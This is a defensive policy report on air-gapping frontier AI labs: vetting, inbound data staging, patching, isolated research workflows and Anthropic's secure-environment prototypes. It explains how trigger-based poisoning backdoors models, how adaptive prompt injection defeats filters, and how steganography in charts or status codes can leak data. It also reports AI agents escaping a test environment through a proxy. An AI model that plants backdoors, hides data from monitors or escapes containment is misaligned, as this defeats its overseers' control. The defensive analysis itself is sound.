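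This nearly happened in June 2026. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the order on June 30, but it could issue a similar one for another model. A company should at least be able to restrict some people's access to a model without cutting off everyone else.

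US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the US as an export to that person's country. Defence and semiconductor companies handle this with technology control plans, which set out who may see what, and they log who opens which files. Just Security recommends similar plans for AI companies, but with logs of prompts and outputs, because an AI model can generate controlled information on request.

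Just Security also recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, not by nationality alone. US arms export rules already permit some transfers to foreign employees if the employer screens for risks such as regular travel to certain countries, business ties there, or continuing contact with their agents. This seems fairer than a citizenship rule and is probably more useful, since a foreign state can also bribe an American. But the screening is hardest for people who have spent most of their lives in a hostile country, where an investigator may not be able to trust the records or references. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out what should count as equivalent screening for non-citizens and foreign offices.

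Formal government clearances would not solve this. Thiergart's talk called the US process too slow for the AI industry. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about bringing outside AI experts into government during a crisis.

State law limits what companies can do themselves. When an employer uses an outside firm's investigative report on a candidate, California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Just Security cites Senate testimony that the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Thiergart and colleagues also question how much monitoring is possible under California's general privacy law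 and Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints.

The simplest secure arrangement would put the researchers next to the accelerators, on a remote site with plenty of land and power, but according to Thiergart's talk, frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert. The draft avoids this problem by allowing Red Zone offices in cities. The company then has to shield and soundproof part of an office building with neighbours on several sides, and rely on its long-distance links. Engineers can live in San Francisco under this arrangement, but they still cannot work from home, because a home is not a Red Zone.

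### Private or government vetting

Thiergart and colleagues call their levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5.

A company that does its own vetting can start now, include foreign staff, and set its own pace. It also sees its employees every day, so it may notice a grudge or sudden money trouble before a government investigator would. Government clearances can also miss spies. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI both held clearances while spying for Moscow for years. A company that limits how fast weights can leave and requires two people for sensitive operations depends less on judging each person correctly.

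However, a company cannot search intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. Gekker and colleagues write that standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, and cannot identify vulnerability to blackmail or problematic foreign intelligence contacts. Government investigators also examine areas such as finances, travel and foreign contacts, and may use a polygraph. Lying to them can have legal consequences beyond losing the job.

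Gekker and colleagues point to North Korean operatives who obtained US IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. A Red Zone would stop impostors who work remotely, because employees have to turn up in person, but not a real researcher whom a state had recruited years earlier. At SL5, the attacker has the time and money to recruit such a person, so private vetting alone looks inadequate for the people with the most access.

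Like RAND in 2024, Gekker and colleagues think SL5 needs help from the national security community. They estimate that reaching it will take at least five years. Counting from early 2026, that means 2031 at the earliest, at least two years after the SL5 Task Force's target. Nevo also calls for government-developed screening, but is a senior author of the Gekker paper, so their opinions are not independent.

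Government agencies could run selected checks on staff, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, and give the company a recommendation without issuing a clearance. The government would keep the sensitive details, which, according to Just Security, could also ease the conflict with California's disclosure rules. In the UK, the Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021) describes a similar division of labour, in which the government vets staff and companies manage them afterwards. Nevo cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for exceptions to employment law.

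The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directed US defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days (by early October). It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" and improving the physical security of data centres as possible kinds of help, but does not require agencies to offer either. It also cannot override state employment law.

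It is probably best to use government checks for the weight custodians and anyone who can reach the servers unaccompanied, and private vetting for everyone else. This limits the slowest and most intrusive process to a small group. It also gives a government some say over whom the company trusts, which is a serious drawback if the company also wants protection from that government.

A company that certifies its own site can open it without waiting for an agency to inspect it, but the security officer who approves the site works for executives who have paid for it and want to use it. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this approval, compared with government accreditation, as an open question.

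Some security requirements are easier to check than others. An outside laboratory can measure how much signal gets through a shielded wall, and anyone can time the guards with a stopwatch. Finding a device hidden in the structure during construction is much harder. In the 1980s, the US stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after finding listening devices built into it. To search for such devices, a company would want help from a government that knows how other states plant them, preferably while the walls are still open.

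## Bringing data and software in safely

A company that isolates its development environment still has to bring in data and software every day. Each delivery gives an attacker a way to get in without using the network. The table lists what an isolated development environment needs. The frequencies and dangers in it are judgements.

| What enters | How often | Main danger | Cost of a late delivery |
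|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, including stored copies of web pages | Large deliveries every few weeks or months | Poisoned documents | Models lack recent knowledge |
| Open-source packages | Daily | Malicious code in a package or something it depends on | Researchers cannot try new methods |
| Security patches | Weekly, plus urgent ones | A tampered update | Known flaws stay open |
| Drivers and firmware | Every month or two | Hostile code that runs beneath the operating system | Flaws in the chips' own protections stay open |
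| Papers and documentation | Daily | Hidden instructions to AI models that read them | Researchers fall behind the field |
| Models from elsewhere | Occasionally | Backdoors in the weights, or in code supplied with them | Staff lack tools and points of comparison |

Government laboratories already import outside models. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that was due to move to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in late August that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado. Those seven months included moving the machine, so they are a poor guide to how long the import itself took.

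### From the staging area to the network

Thiergart and colleagues set out most of the inbound procedure in their draft. They require all code in a Weight Enclave to be signed, and step 5 extends that rule to every delivery.

1. **Receipt.** Staff download files into a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. They record the source, the version and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
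2. **Automated screening.** Software looks for malware, known flaws and content meant to compromise AI models. It has to cover text, images, audio, video, code and structured data, whatever the company plans to do with them.
3. **Quarantine.** Anything that fails a check, or that the scanner cannot process, goes into separate storage and cannot move on.
4. **Human review.** A reviewer examines quarantined files and clears or rejects them.
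5. **Signing.** An approver signs the hash of each cleared file, and internal systems refuse files without a valid signature.
6. **One-way transfer.** The files cross to the isolated network by a route that carries nothing back.
7. **Record.** The company logs the transfer and notes which version of each detector screened the data.

Staff can also convert files to a simpler format during screening. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB (2025), says this destroys most malicious active content. Converting a PDF to plain text removes embedded scripts, but it keeps any sentence written to mislead an AI model.

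Thiergart and colleagues' draft is inconsistent about human review. In the overview, all external data stays in staging until it passes both automated detection and human review. The detailed controls require human review only for quarantined data, and allow reviewers to check a sample if there is too much. Only the second approach is workable for training data, since nobody can read billions of documents. They don't say what happens to quarantined files outside the sample, and the safest rule is to discard them.

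The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), which cover Australian government systems, give a good model for the log. The log should show who authorised each transfer, what moved, from where to where, when, why and how. For secret and top secret systems, staff have to verify the whole log at least once a month.

Recording the detector version lets the company rescan old deliveries when a better detector becomes available. This works well for software, which staff can remove, but less well for training data, because deleting a poisoned document does not change a model that has already learned from it. The record should therefore also show which training runs used each delivery, so the company knows which models to test or retrain.

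### Links, disks and mirrors

A hardware one-way link, or data diode, usually consists of an optical fibre with a transmitter outside the secure environment and only a receiver inside. No software can make it send data back, because the inside end has no transmitter. Ordinary network protocols require the receiver to acknowledge each piece of data, so the equipment at both ends has to work without replies, usually by adding error-correcting data or sending the data twice.

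Livermore Computing, which runs the supercomputers at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, lets users move files to its classified network by one-way link or by tape. Files sent over the link typically arrive within 10 to 15 minutes. For tape transfers, operators write the files to tape, carry it across and load it, generally within four hours. Tape users get an email when their files arrive, but link users get no notice, presumably because the link cannot carry a confirmation back.

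An internal package mirror is a server inside the isolated network that holds approved software for staff to install. Staff still have to copy the software onto it over a network link or on a disk. NHS England runs one for researchers who analyse health data on a platform without open internet access. It holds approved packages for the Python and R programming languages.

| Method | Speed | Auditability | Remaining path outward |
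|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware one-way link | Minutes for ordinary files | Good, because every file passes one point that can log it automatically | None through the link itself |
| Physical media | Hours, but suits very large deliveries | Depends on staff recording and accounting for every disk | A disk that goes back outside can carry data with it |
| Internal mirror | Seconds for software already approved | Good, because the server logs who installed which version | None if it is filled only by one-way transfer |

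The company can keep disks from carrying data out by using write-once discs or by destroying drives after use, but neither measure stops a disk from bringing malware in.

Many ordinary companies use a caching proxy, which looks like a mirror but fetches packages from the internet on request. The proxy has a two-way connection, and OpenAI (2026) reported that OpenAI models escaped a test environment through one in July 2026. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the proxy was "entirely unnecessary". Agents could have sent their requests to people or other agents outside, who would then put the packages in a read-only location. This is slower but gives the same access to software without an open connection.

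Links also suit text better than video. A text dataset of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, is 60 terabytes and would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 hours. Ten petabytes of video would take 93 days, so staff would do better to carry it in on about 330 large drives.

It is unclear whether the SL5 draft permits a data diode. The draft prohibits external network connections and calls for physically separate staging areas, which on a strict reading leaves only physical media. But the NIST text it builds on lists hardware-enforced one-way flow as an acceptable mechanism. A diode seems better for daily deliveries, since people make mistakes when they carry disks back and forth. US defence agencies have also moved away from disks. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes how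 one software programme replaced manual CD burning with an approved electronic transfer service.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against relying on a single appliance between two networks to eliminate risk. A data diode, for example, restricts data to one direction but can still let a malicious file through.

### One package from request to use

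Suppose a researcher wants a statistics package that depends on 80 others. Genes & Health's *How to get new software installed* tells users of a genetic research environment, which has no internet access, to expect to wait a few days to a week for new software. Precision Federal, a US contractor, suggests that adding one library on a classified network might take two weeks. The timetable below is hypothetical but fits within that range.

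On Monday, the researcher searches the internal mirror and doesn't find the package. A request for it has to leave the isolated network, so the researcher walks to an internet-connected computer in a Black Zone and files the request there.

On Tuesday, staff in the staging area work out the exact version of each of the 80 dependencies and download them all. They then test the installation on a copy of the internal set-up. Otherwise, they would discover a missing dependency only after the transfer, and everyone would have to start again. *Emulating the air-gapped experience* (Grover and Banasik, 2025) describes an emulator of this kind that Google sells for its own air-gapped systems.

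On Wednesday, automated screening clears 75 of the 81 packages. Of the other six, four contain compiled code that the scanner cannot match to any public source code, and two have known security flaws. Reviewers spend until the following Tuesday rebuilding the four from source and finding newer versions of the two. One of the newer versions needs a dependency that wasn't on the list, which also has to be screened.

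On the second Wednesday, an approver signs the files, they cross the link in 15 minutes, and the researcher installs everything in a minute or two. The process took nine days, and the transfer accounted for almost none of it, so a faster link would not have helped. More reviewers would have shortened the process, and so would a larger mirror, because most researchers want the same few thousand packages.

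The delay also depends on where the package will run. The draft allows code without a full human review to run in confined environments on the wider SL5 Network, so a package that passes automated screening could be in use there by Wednesday of the first week. Inside a Weight Enclave, all 81 packages would need testing designed to counter a state attacker. For most of them, rewriting the few functions the researcher needs would be quicker. Data Safe Haven's *Software approval policy*, written for research on sensitive data, makes a similar distinction and limits its most sensitive projects to a vetted list.

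Download requests can also leak information, because someone watching which unusual packages a company fetches could guess what its researchers are working on. The company can avoid this by regularly copying a whole public repository into the staging area and screening each package only when a researcher asks for it. For Python, the copy takes up tens of terabytes.

A scan that finds no problems may not have checked every component. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain*, a sponsored article by a company that sells software for this purpose, describes a scan of flight control software that found no problems in the components that shipped. A third of those components had no usable version number, so the scanner could not match them to a list of flawed versions. Staff should treat a component without a usable version number as having failed the check.

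### Why screening misses poisoned data

*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* says that NIST's draft lists keeping training sets untainted as a reason for physical air-gapping. An air gap can keep an intruder from altering the data after they arrive, but it cannot stop anyone from planting poisoned documents on the web before the company collects them.

An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to plant a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but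 worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

The result suggests that larger datasets may be no safer, contrary to the natural assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of the data. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger or for more useful backdoors. The experiment measured how much poisoned data an attack needs, but didn't test how well that data can be hidden. A filter could easily find random tokens, but a state would write fluent documents that each look harmless to a reader who doesn't know the trigger.

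Filtering out poisoned documents is very hard. If a filter caught 99% of them, an attacker could plant 25,000 and still get 250 through. If the filter also wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, a dataset of 10 billion documents would produce 10 million false alarms. At a minute each, reviewing them would take one person about 83 working years. The company would have to throw them away unread, which is acceptable for web pages but not for scarce material such as expert-written code.

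Text meant to manipulate a model as it reads is no easier to catch. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such text, including filters that try to detect it. Most of the defences had stopped almost all attacks in their original papers, but attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The researchers could try repeatedly and see what worked, whereas an outsider who sends files to a closed staging area gets no reply. The isolated company loses this advantage if the attacker obtains a copy of the filter to practise on.

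Some hostile text is also useful. A paper about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) will quote jailbreaks, and the company's safety researchers need to read it. They may also want collections of jailbreaks for testing. The company has to let this material in but keep it out of training data and away from agents with broad access.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that the best available defences are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They still require staging and ask companies to fund detection research. Until that research succeeds, a company should assume that some poisoned data will get through and limit what a poisoned model can do. It can favour sources whose history it can trace, keep agents in confined environments, and avoid relying on a single model to approve security-critical code. Comparing models trained with and without a suspect source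 might also help, although testers would find a backdoor only if they happened to use its trigger.

### Patching behind an air gap

When a vendor publishes a security patch, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, so users need to install the fix before someone exploits it. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average time to exploitation at 63 days for flaws from 2018 and 2019, and at five days for flaws from 2023. Those figures predate today's models, and OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that AI is speeding up both the discovery and exploitation of flaws.

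An isolated network is slower to patch. Sonatype points out that fixes cannot arrive faster than transfers do, which means days for a programme with weekly deliveries and perhaps a quarter for one that treats each transfer as exceptional. A patch that just misses a weekly delivery and then needs three days of testing takes ten days to install, by which time attackers may have had a working exploit for a week.

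The air gap makes up for some of this, because the attacker still has to get the exploit inside. A flaw in a web server that only staff can reach is less urgent than the same flaw in a server on the internet. The exceptions are systems that outside data reach first, such as the scanners in the staging area and any program that opens incoming files, because an attacker can send them an exploit in an ordinary delivery. The encryptors on links between sites are also exposed, since an eavesdropper can reach the cable. The company should patch all of these within a day or two, which is easy in the staging area if that area has its own internet connection.

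Patching quickly also carries a risk, because the update may be malicious. In 2024, someone hid a backdoor in an official release of xz Utils, a compression tool used across Linux systems, after spending about two years gaining the maintainer's trust. An engineer found it about five weeks later after noticing that logins were slightly slow. A mirror that held back new releases for two months would not have distributed the compromised version.

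Delaying updates protects the company against bad ones but leaves it exposed to old flaws for longer. The best compromise is probably to hold ordinary releases for several weeks but admit security fixes quickly, once a reviewer has read the changed lines. Where possible, staff should add just the fix to the version they already use, which leaves much less new code to check. Attackers will try to pass off malicious changes as urgent fixes, so the company's most experienced reviewers should check them.

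Firmware is harder, since the company usually cannot read the code or write its own fix. It can try the update on a few accelerators outside the Weight Enclave, check that memory isolation and attestation still work, and then install it between training runs. It also has to remove the old firmware from the list of versions it accepts. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall the flawed version, which still has the manufacturer's valid signature.

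A capable model on the SL5 Network might eventually look for flaws in the company's own software and propose fixes that don't have to be brought in from outside. People would need to check those fixes in case the model is compromised, but the company would no longer depend on vendors and deliveries for all its repairs.

Until then, staff also need to know which newly found flaws affect their software. Sonatype recommends carrying signed lists of these flaws across the boundary on a schedule and comparing them with an inventory of everything installed. US government guidance quoted by Tidelift, another software vendor, calls for recurring checks of open-source libraries. The lists are small, so the company could import them daily even if it brings in software weekly.

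### Signs that the procedure is failing

A stale package mirror is often the earliest sign that the review process is failing. If the newest version of a popular package available inside the environment is eight months old, the review team is overloaded or has stopped work. Researchers will then get what they need in other ways, such as retyping code from a printout or hiding a package in a delivery of training data. The company should track the median time from request to use and the number of requests. A sudden drop in requests may mean researchers have given up on the official process.

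Emergency exemptions from screening are more dangerous because each one seems reasonable. For example, a manager might let an engineer bring in a vendor's repair tool unscreened during an outage. If the tool works, the next engineer can cite that exemption as a precedent. Every exemption should have a named owner and an expiry date, and the monthly check of the transfer log should count the exemptions. If staff keep using them for the same kind of delivery, the normal route is too slow for it and needs fixing.

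Forgotten connections usually begin as temporary ones. For example, a contractor attaches a modem to a cooling controller during installation, or someone gives a staging machine a second network cable to speed up a large import. Searching for live connections will find some of these. Comparing the software on internal machines with the transfer log can reveal others, because a file that came from outside but isn't in the log must have arrived by an unmonitored route.

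## Doing research inside the environment

Isolation slows some parts of a researcher's work far more than others. Suppose a covered model now confidently answers questions that it used to say it couldn't answer. A researcher suspects the last round of fine-tuning and wants to try a gentler version, look inside the model for the cause, and show colleagues a chart. The experiment and its timings are hypothetical, but most of the rules that apply to it come from the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

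### Writing the code

The researcher leaves their phone outside a Red Zone office in San Francisco and sits down at a wired terminal. Writing code there feels fairly normal, because the editor, the company's shared code and the package mirror are all on the SL5 Network. Looking things up is slower because the terminal can't search the web, so the researcher relies on stored copies of papers and documentation, or walks to an internet-connected computer in a Black Zone. Colleagues in other Red Zones can reply by text but not by video, and a colleague at home can't see the code.

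An AI assistant writes much of the code. It has to run inside the SL5 Network because a prompt to an outside service would send research out of the network. AI companies can arrange this more easily than most organizations because they can host their own models. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's o3 on its own supercomputer. Other companies' coding tools are harder to set up because each vendor has to supply a version that works offline.

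If the assistant is a covered model, its answers use some of the Weight Enclave's outgoing allowance. At 50 tokens a second per agent, 500 researchers with five agents each would need 2 megabits per second. A weaker model can run outside the enclave and use none of the allowance, so it makes sense to give it routine jobs such as completing half-written lines.

### Launching the run

The researcher first tries the gentler fine-tuning method on a small model, using a confined machine outside the enclave. Nobody has to approve the code, and a result comes back within the hour. Thiergart and colleagues allow this so that people and AI agents can try ideas quickly. A confined machine has few privileges and holds no covered weights to steal. Software that runs on the SL5 Network outside these confined machines needs approval in principle, but the company can decide how strictly to apply the rule,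 balancing security against speed.

Fine-tuning the covered model itself has to happen in a Weight Enclave, where only tested and signed code may run. The draft lets each company decide how to test and sign the code. In a sensible procedure, the researcher would first submit the change to the shared code. A build system that the researcher doesn't control would then assemble the program and test it on a dummy model, and a reviewer would read what has changed. A device that holds the signing key would sign the finished program, and machines in the enclave would check the signature before running it. The signature proves that the enclave is running the program the reviewer approved, but the reviewer may still have missed a problem in the code.

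Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding environments in Weight Enclaves. The best-known example is the notebook, which runs each piece of code as soon as the researcher enters it. Many researchers work this way all day, but a notebook connected to the weights would let anyone who hijacked the researcher's terminal run commands on the weights. Signing the notebook software would not help, because the signed software would still run any code typed into it.

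A flexible settings file can cause the same problem. Researchers can reasonably be allowed to change the learning rate of an approved training program without another review. But if the settings can also contain formulas or determine where the program writes its output, they amount to unsigned code. The table shows how a company might apply the rules. The entry on settings is a suggestion, and the others follow from the draft.

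| What the researcher wants to do | Where it runs | New signature needed |
|---|---|---|
| Try a new training method on a small model | Confined machine | No |
| Ask a covered model a question | Weight Enclave | No, the question enters as data |
| Change the learning rate in an approved program | Weight Enclave | No, if the program accepts only values within a fixed range |
| Fine-tune a covered model with a new method | Weight Enclave | Yes |
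| Run one new line of code on the model's internal states | Weight Enclave | Yes |

### Debugging

A run might crash after 40 minutes because a number in the model has grown too large for the chip to represent. On an ordinary cluster, the researcher would inspect the values, change a line and try again. In the isolated environment, the error message can leave as text, but the values stay inside, and each attempted fix is a new program that needs a signature.

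If fixing the bug takes 15 attempts at two minutes each, the researcher needs half an hour on an ordinary cluster. If each attempt has to wait two hours for testing and review, the same fix takes 30 hours, or almost four working days. If the researcher can make 12 of the attempts on a stand-in model outside the enclave, the total falls to about six and a half hours. Good stand-ins and fast reviewers therefore save the company a lot of time.

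Researchers can debug on a stand-in that has the same structure as the covered model but random weights. This will expose many ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong file name or a program that needs too much memory. It may not reproduce an overflow that depends on the real weights, or a fault that appears only when thousands of chips work together. For these cases, the signed program needs good diagnostics built in before its first run. For example, it could save its recent history inside the enclave and report which layer failed first.

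A crash at 3 a.m. takes longer to fix than one during the workday, because nobody can log in from home. If a run on 10,000 accelerators stops for six hours until a reviewer arrives, the company loses 60,000 accelerator-hours. A company training at this scale will probably need engineers and reviewers in the building overnight.

### Looking inside the model

When the fine-tuning run eventually finishes, the model is still overconfident, so the researcher turns to interpretability. They record the model's internal states as it answers questions, look for a pattern that tracks its confidence, then suppress that pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. They use each result to choose the next test, and might run 30 tests in a productive afternoon. This work requires both access to the real weights and the ability to change code quickly, but the draft does not allow the researcher to have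 both.

A company could partly solve this by signing one general tool with a fixed set of operations. The researcher could ask it to record a layer, compare two sets of prompts or suppress a pattern, and each request would count as data. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic service, already lets researchers run similar experiments remotely on large models, although those models' weights are public, so the service doesn't need to hide them.

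An attacker could use such a menu to extract the weights, but only slowly. If each request returns 1,000 numbers of 16 bits, moving 125 gigabytes, the size of a heavily compressed trillion-parameter model, would take more than 62 million requests, or about two years at one request a second. So the menu can be fairly generous, provided that the tool works on a read-only copy and the company counts requests. Its main weakness is that it covers only known methods. Much interpretability research consists of inventing new ones, and each would still need a review.

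Researchers can develop a method on a smaller model and sign only the finished version. But the behaviour they want to explain may exist only in the covered model. The company could train a smaller model to imitate the covered one, but a closer imitation is more likely to need the same protection.

Another option is to let a few people use notebooks in a closed room inside the enclave's facility, on a machine that holds a read-only copy of the model and has no network connection. RAND's SL3 measures include a similar room, and Nevo suggests security-vetted APIs for access to sensitive assets, with the most flexible kinds of access air-gapped. The draft's ban would rule out the notebooks. The room would also let a disloyal researcher work next to readable weights, and the enclave might be hours from the office. For a small, well-vetted interpretability team, an exception to the ban still seems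 better than a two-hour wait for every line of code.

The closed room does not help AI agents, which could run a new test every few seconds if nobody had to approve each one. Their experiments run outside the enclave, so agents can study a covered model's internals only through tools that someone has already signed. A company could let another AI model approve the agents' code, but if that model were compromised, it might approve an attack.

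Human approval is also a weak safeguard when people have too many requests to review. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of its permission requests, and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Those users were not trained security reviewers, and many of the requests were probably harmless. But the finding is a good reason to have people carefully review a few reusable tools rather than hundreds of small changes a day.

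### Getting a chart out

The researcher finds the pattern and wants to show colleagues a chart of it. The chart first has to cross from the Weight Enclave to the rest of the SL5 Network, and it is too small for the cap on outgoing data to matter. The danger is steganography, hiding data inside something that looks innocent. A chart of 1,000 by 800 pixels has 2.4 million colour values. Changing the last bit of each would be invisible to the eye and could hide 300 kilobytes, about 75 times the size of a two-page description of a training method.

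Thiergart and colleagues call for monitoring to detect steganography, but leaving less room for it is simpler. The enclave could send out only the 200 numbers behind the chart, and the researcher could draw it outside. However, if each number has 16 digits and the chart needs only three, the spare digits could hide more than 30 encryption keys, so signed software in the enclave should round the numbers to three digits before they leave.

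Most charts can stay on the SL5 Network, because the colleagues who want to see them also work there. A result meant for a regulator, a journal or a director without access has to cross the air gap. The draft is much less specific about how results leave the network than about how data enters it, so a company needs its own procedure. The researcher could file a request naming the recipient and purpose, and software could reduce the material to plain text and rounded numbers. Someone who knows the research and someone from security would then both have to approve it before staff copied it to a write-once disc and logged the release.

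The reviewer who knows the research has the harder job, because a chart's title may reveal more than its data. A rival who sees a graph showing that a method works at large scale learns that the method is worth trying.

Medical researchers already work under similar rules. In many secure environments for health data, they analyse patient records through a remote desktop, and trained staff check every table or chart before it leaves. The staff look for details that could identify someone, such as a table showing that three people in one town have a rare disease. The check typically takes a few working days.

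OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English health records, is the closest parallel to a Weight Enclave. Researchers write and test their code on dummy data, the platform runs it on the real records, and staff check the summary results before release. In 2020, researchers used it to study deaths from COVID-19 among 17 million adults. The study is good evidence that people can do serious research on data they cannot browse.

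The comparison is weaker for delays. A health researcher may need only a few releases per project, whereas an AI researcher needs results every hour. If the slow human check applies only at the air gap, most of those results never wait for it. Health data checkers also have clearer rules, such as a minimum number of patients in each cell of a table, but no similar rule can determine whether a chart reveals an algorithmic insight. Health data environments mainly guard against carelessness and misuse by approved researchers. Many let people log in from a university or home, which a Red Zone would not.

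### Keeping the work fast

Engineers can do some of the work outside the isolated environment on a connected replica, a copy of the environment's software that runs on ordinary internet-connected machines and holds none of the secrets. They build a tool there with all their usual services, then bring the finished code in through the staging area. Grover and Banasik describe Google's emulator for its air-gapped cloud in these terms. They also quote an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who warns that developers often build on commercial services, discover that the restricted environment doesn't have them, and have to rewrite the software. A replica prevents this only if someone keeps it identical to the real environment.

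For an AI company, the bigger limitation is that the code itself is often what needs to be kept secret. Engineers could safely write a plotting tool or a file converter on a connected replica, but not a new training method, because its source code would reveal the algorithmic insight that the company wants to protect.

Secure offices in cities help with hiring and commuting but don't speed up the work itself. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an informal post addressed to chief information security officers, mentions opening another office for employees who like working from home. Each of these offices would have to be a Red Zone, so a company could probably afford only a few.

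Limited remote connections would be more convenient but also more dangerous. Even a modest version would need an exception to the draft's air gap. Suppose a one-way link sends staff at home an eight-bit status code for each of 1,000 jobs every hour. An attacker who controlled the codes could use them to leak 31 encryption keys an hour. A single alarm for the whole cluster would leak far less and still alert the engineer on call to come in. Letting that engineer fix the problem from home would be riskier, because a hijacked laptop could then also send commands to the cluster.

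The same post recommends preparing early, while staff can still work normally. A company could record, with employees' consent, which websites they use and find a replacement for each, for example by downloading Wikipedia. It could also give engineers an early version of a controlled tool for accessing weights, and let them go back to their old methods while the security team improves it. If the company waits for an emergency, engineers will have to use whatever the security team can build in a hurry. This advice is sensible and most of it requires few resources, though the post offers no data to support it.

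### Evidence from classified networks

The US nuclear weapons laboratories have long developed and run very large simulation programs on classified supercomputers. This is a stronger precedent than health research because the computing is on a similar scale and the laboratories must defend against the same foreign states. Their experience shows that technical staff can do demanding work behind an air gap for years. But the laboratories can take years to develop a simulation program, their staff have government clearances, and they don't lose customers if a rival finishes a month earlier.

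Reported delays on classified networks range from minutes for a file transfer to two weeks for a new software library. Most of that difference probably comes from review, so an AI company that copied the network but not the approval process might have much shorter delays.

Grover and Banasik write that isolation significantly hinders the development and testing of new technology. They blame complex hardware, slow purchasing and limited access to the latest tools. But they were announcing a product meant to solve these problems, and they give no measurements. The delay figures from health and classified settings don't show how much research gets lost either. A company would have to run the same work with and without isolation to find out.

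### Anthropic's mock secure research environment

Anthropic set out to study this question in 2026. The original plan, dated February 19, appears in *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's public safety roadmap. Anthropic promised to choose one to three ambitious security projects by April 1, each meant to resolve its main questions within six months. One candidate was a "Mock Secure Research Environment", which would simulate the company's key workflows under extreme security at a very small scale to show the effect on productivity. It would include isolated networks, matching physical security and "green lines", Anthropic's term for limited remote connections.

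Two other candidates were relevant to isolated research. One was a pilot in which all work with models, including internal research and training, would go through APIs, without direct access to the raw weights. The other was a study of whether confidential computing could cover the whole process of developing a model.

By April 2, Anthropic had chosen the mock environment and a method for verifying which weights produced an output. It did not choose the API pilot, which would have tested much of the workflow described above. The first phase of the mock environment project was an inventory of the necessary components, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic set a deadline of May 15 and warned that it might then give the project a lower priority.

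On May 5, it postponed the deadline to September 30 and moved the staff and resources to a broader programme of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also wrote that, after initial discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive. This assessment deserves some weight because it came from people who know how a frontier company works. But they based it on discussions, before the prototypes were finished, and did not say whether they meant training, inference or both.

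On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had spent most of its effort on prototype environments, running workloads in them to test how much they would reduce productivity. It had also examined the systems that would take longest to adapt for air-gapped operation, listed the controls it needed and begun putting them into production. It planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

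The report gave no costs, timelines or figures for lost productivity. Anthropic may have these internally, since it withholds some security details from the public roadmap. Without a productivity figure, outsiders cannot tell whether isolation slowed the test workloads by 5% or by half.

Anthropic also said that it had focused on other work rather than the matching physical security. The prototypes therefore probably look less burdensome than a real SL5 site, where phone bans, entry vestibules and the end of working from home would all affect researchers. However, early prototypes tend to be clumsy, and better tools could reduce the burden. On the same day, Anthropic added data centre physical security to its broader programme, which has a target date of July 1, 2027.

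The plan to isolate inference suggests that Anthropic had become less sceptical since May, at least about inference. Inference is a sensible place to start because its software changes less often than training code. Nevo likewise recommends small government-backed pilot facilities that support inference but not pretraining, before anyone builds a full-scale site. But isolated inference would cover only the assistant in the experiment above. The researcher would still need somewhere to fine-tune the model and study its internals.

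For the verification project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs from its production systems come from a specific set of weights. It also now signs all its internal token traffic, which has caught one harmless fault. Similar checks in an isolated environment could show that an assistant's code came from the approved model and not from one that an attacker had substituted.

The roadmap listed no further progress on isolation by late November. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pretraining of the company's next frontier model would start in January instead of November, mainly to allow time to improve weight security and alignment (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August, which Nolan (2026) linked to concerns about rogue agents. However, Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's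 delay.

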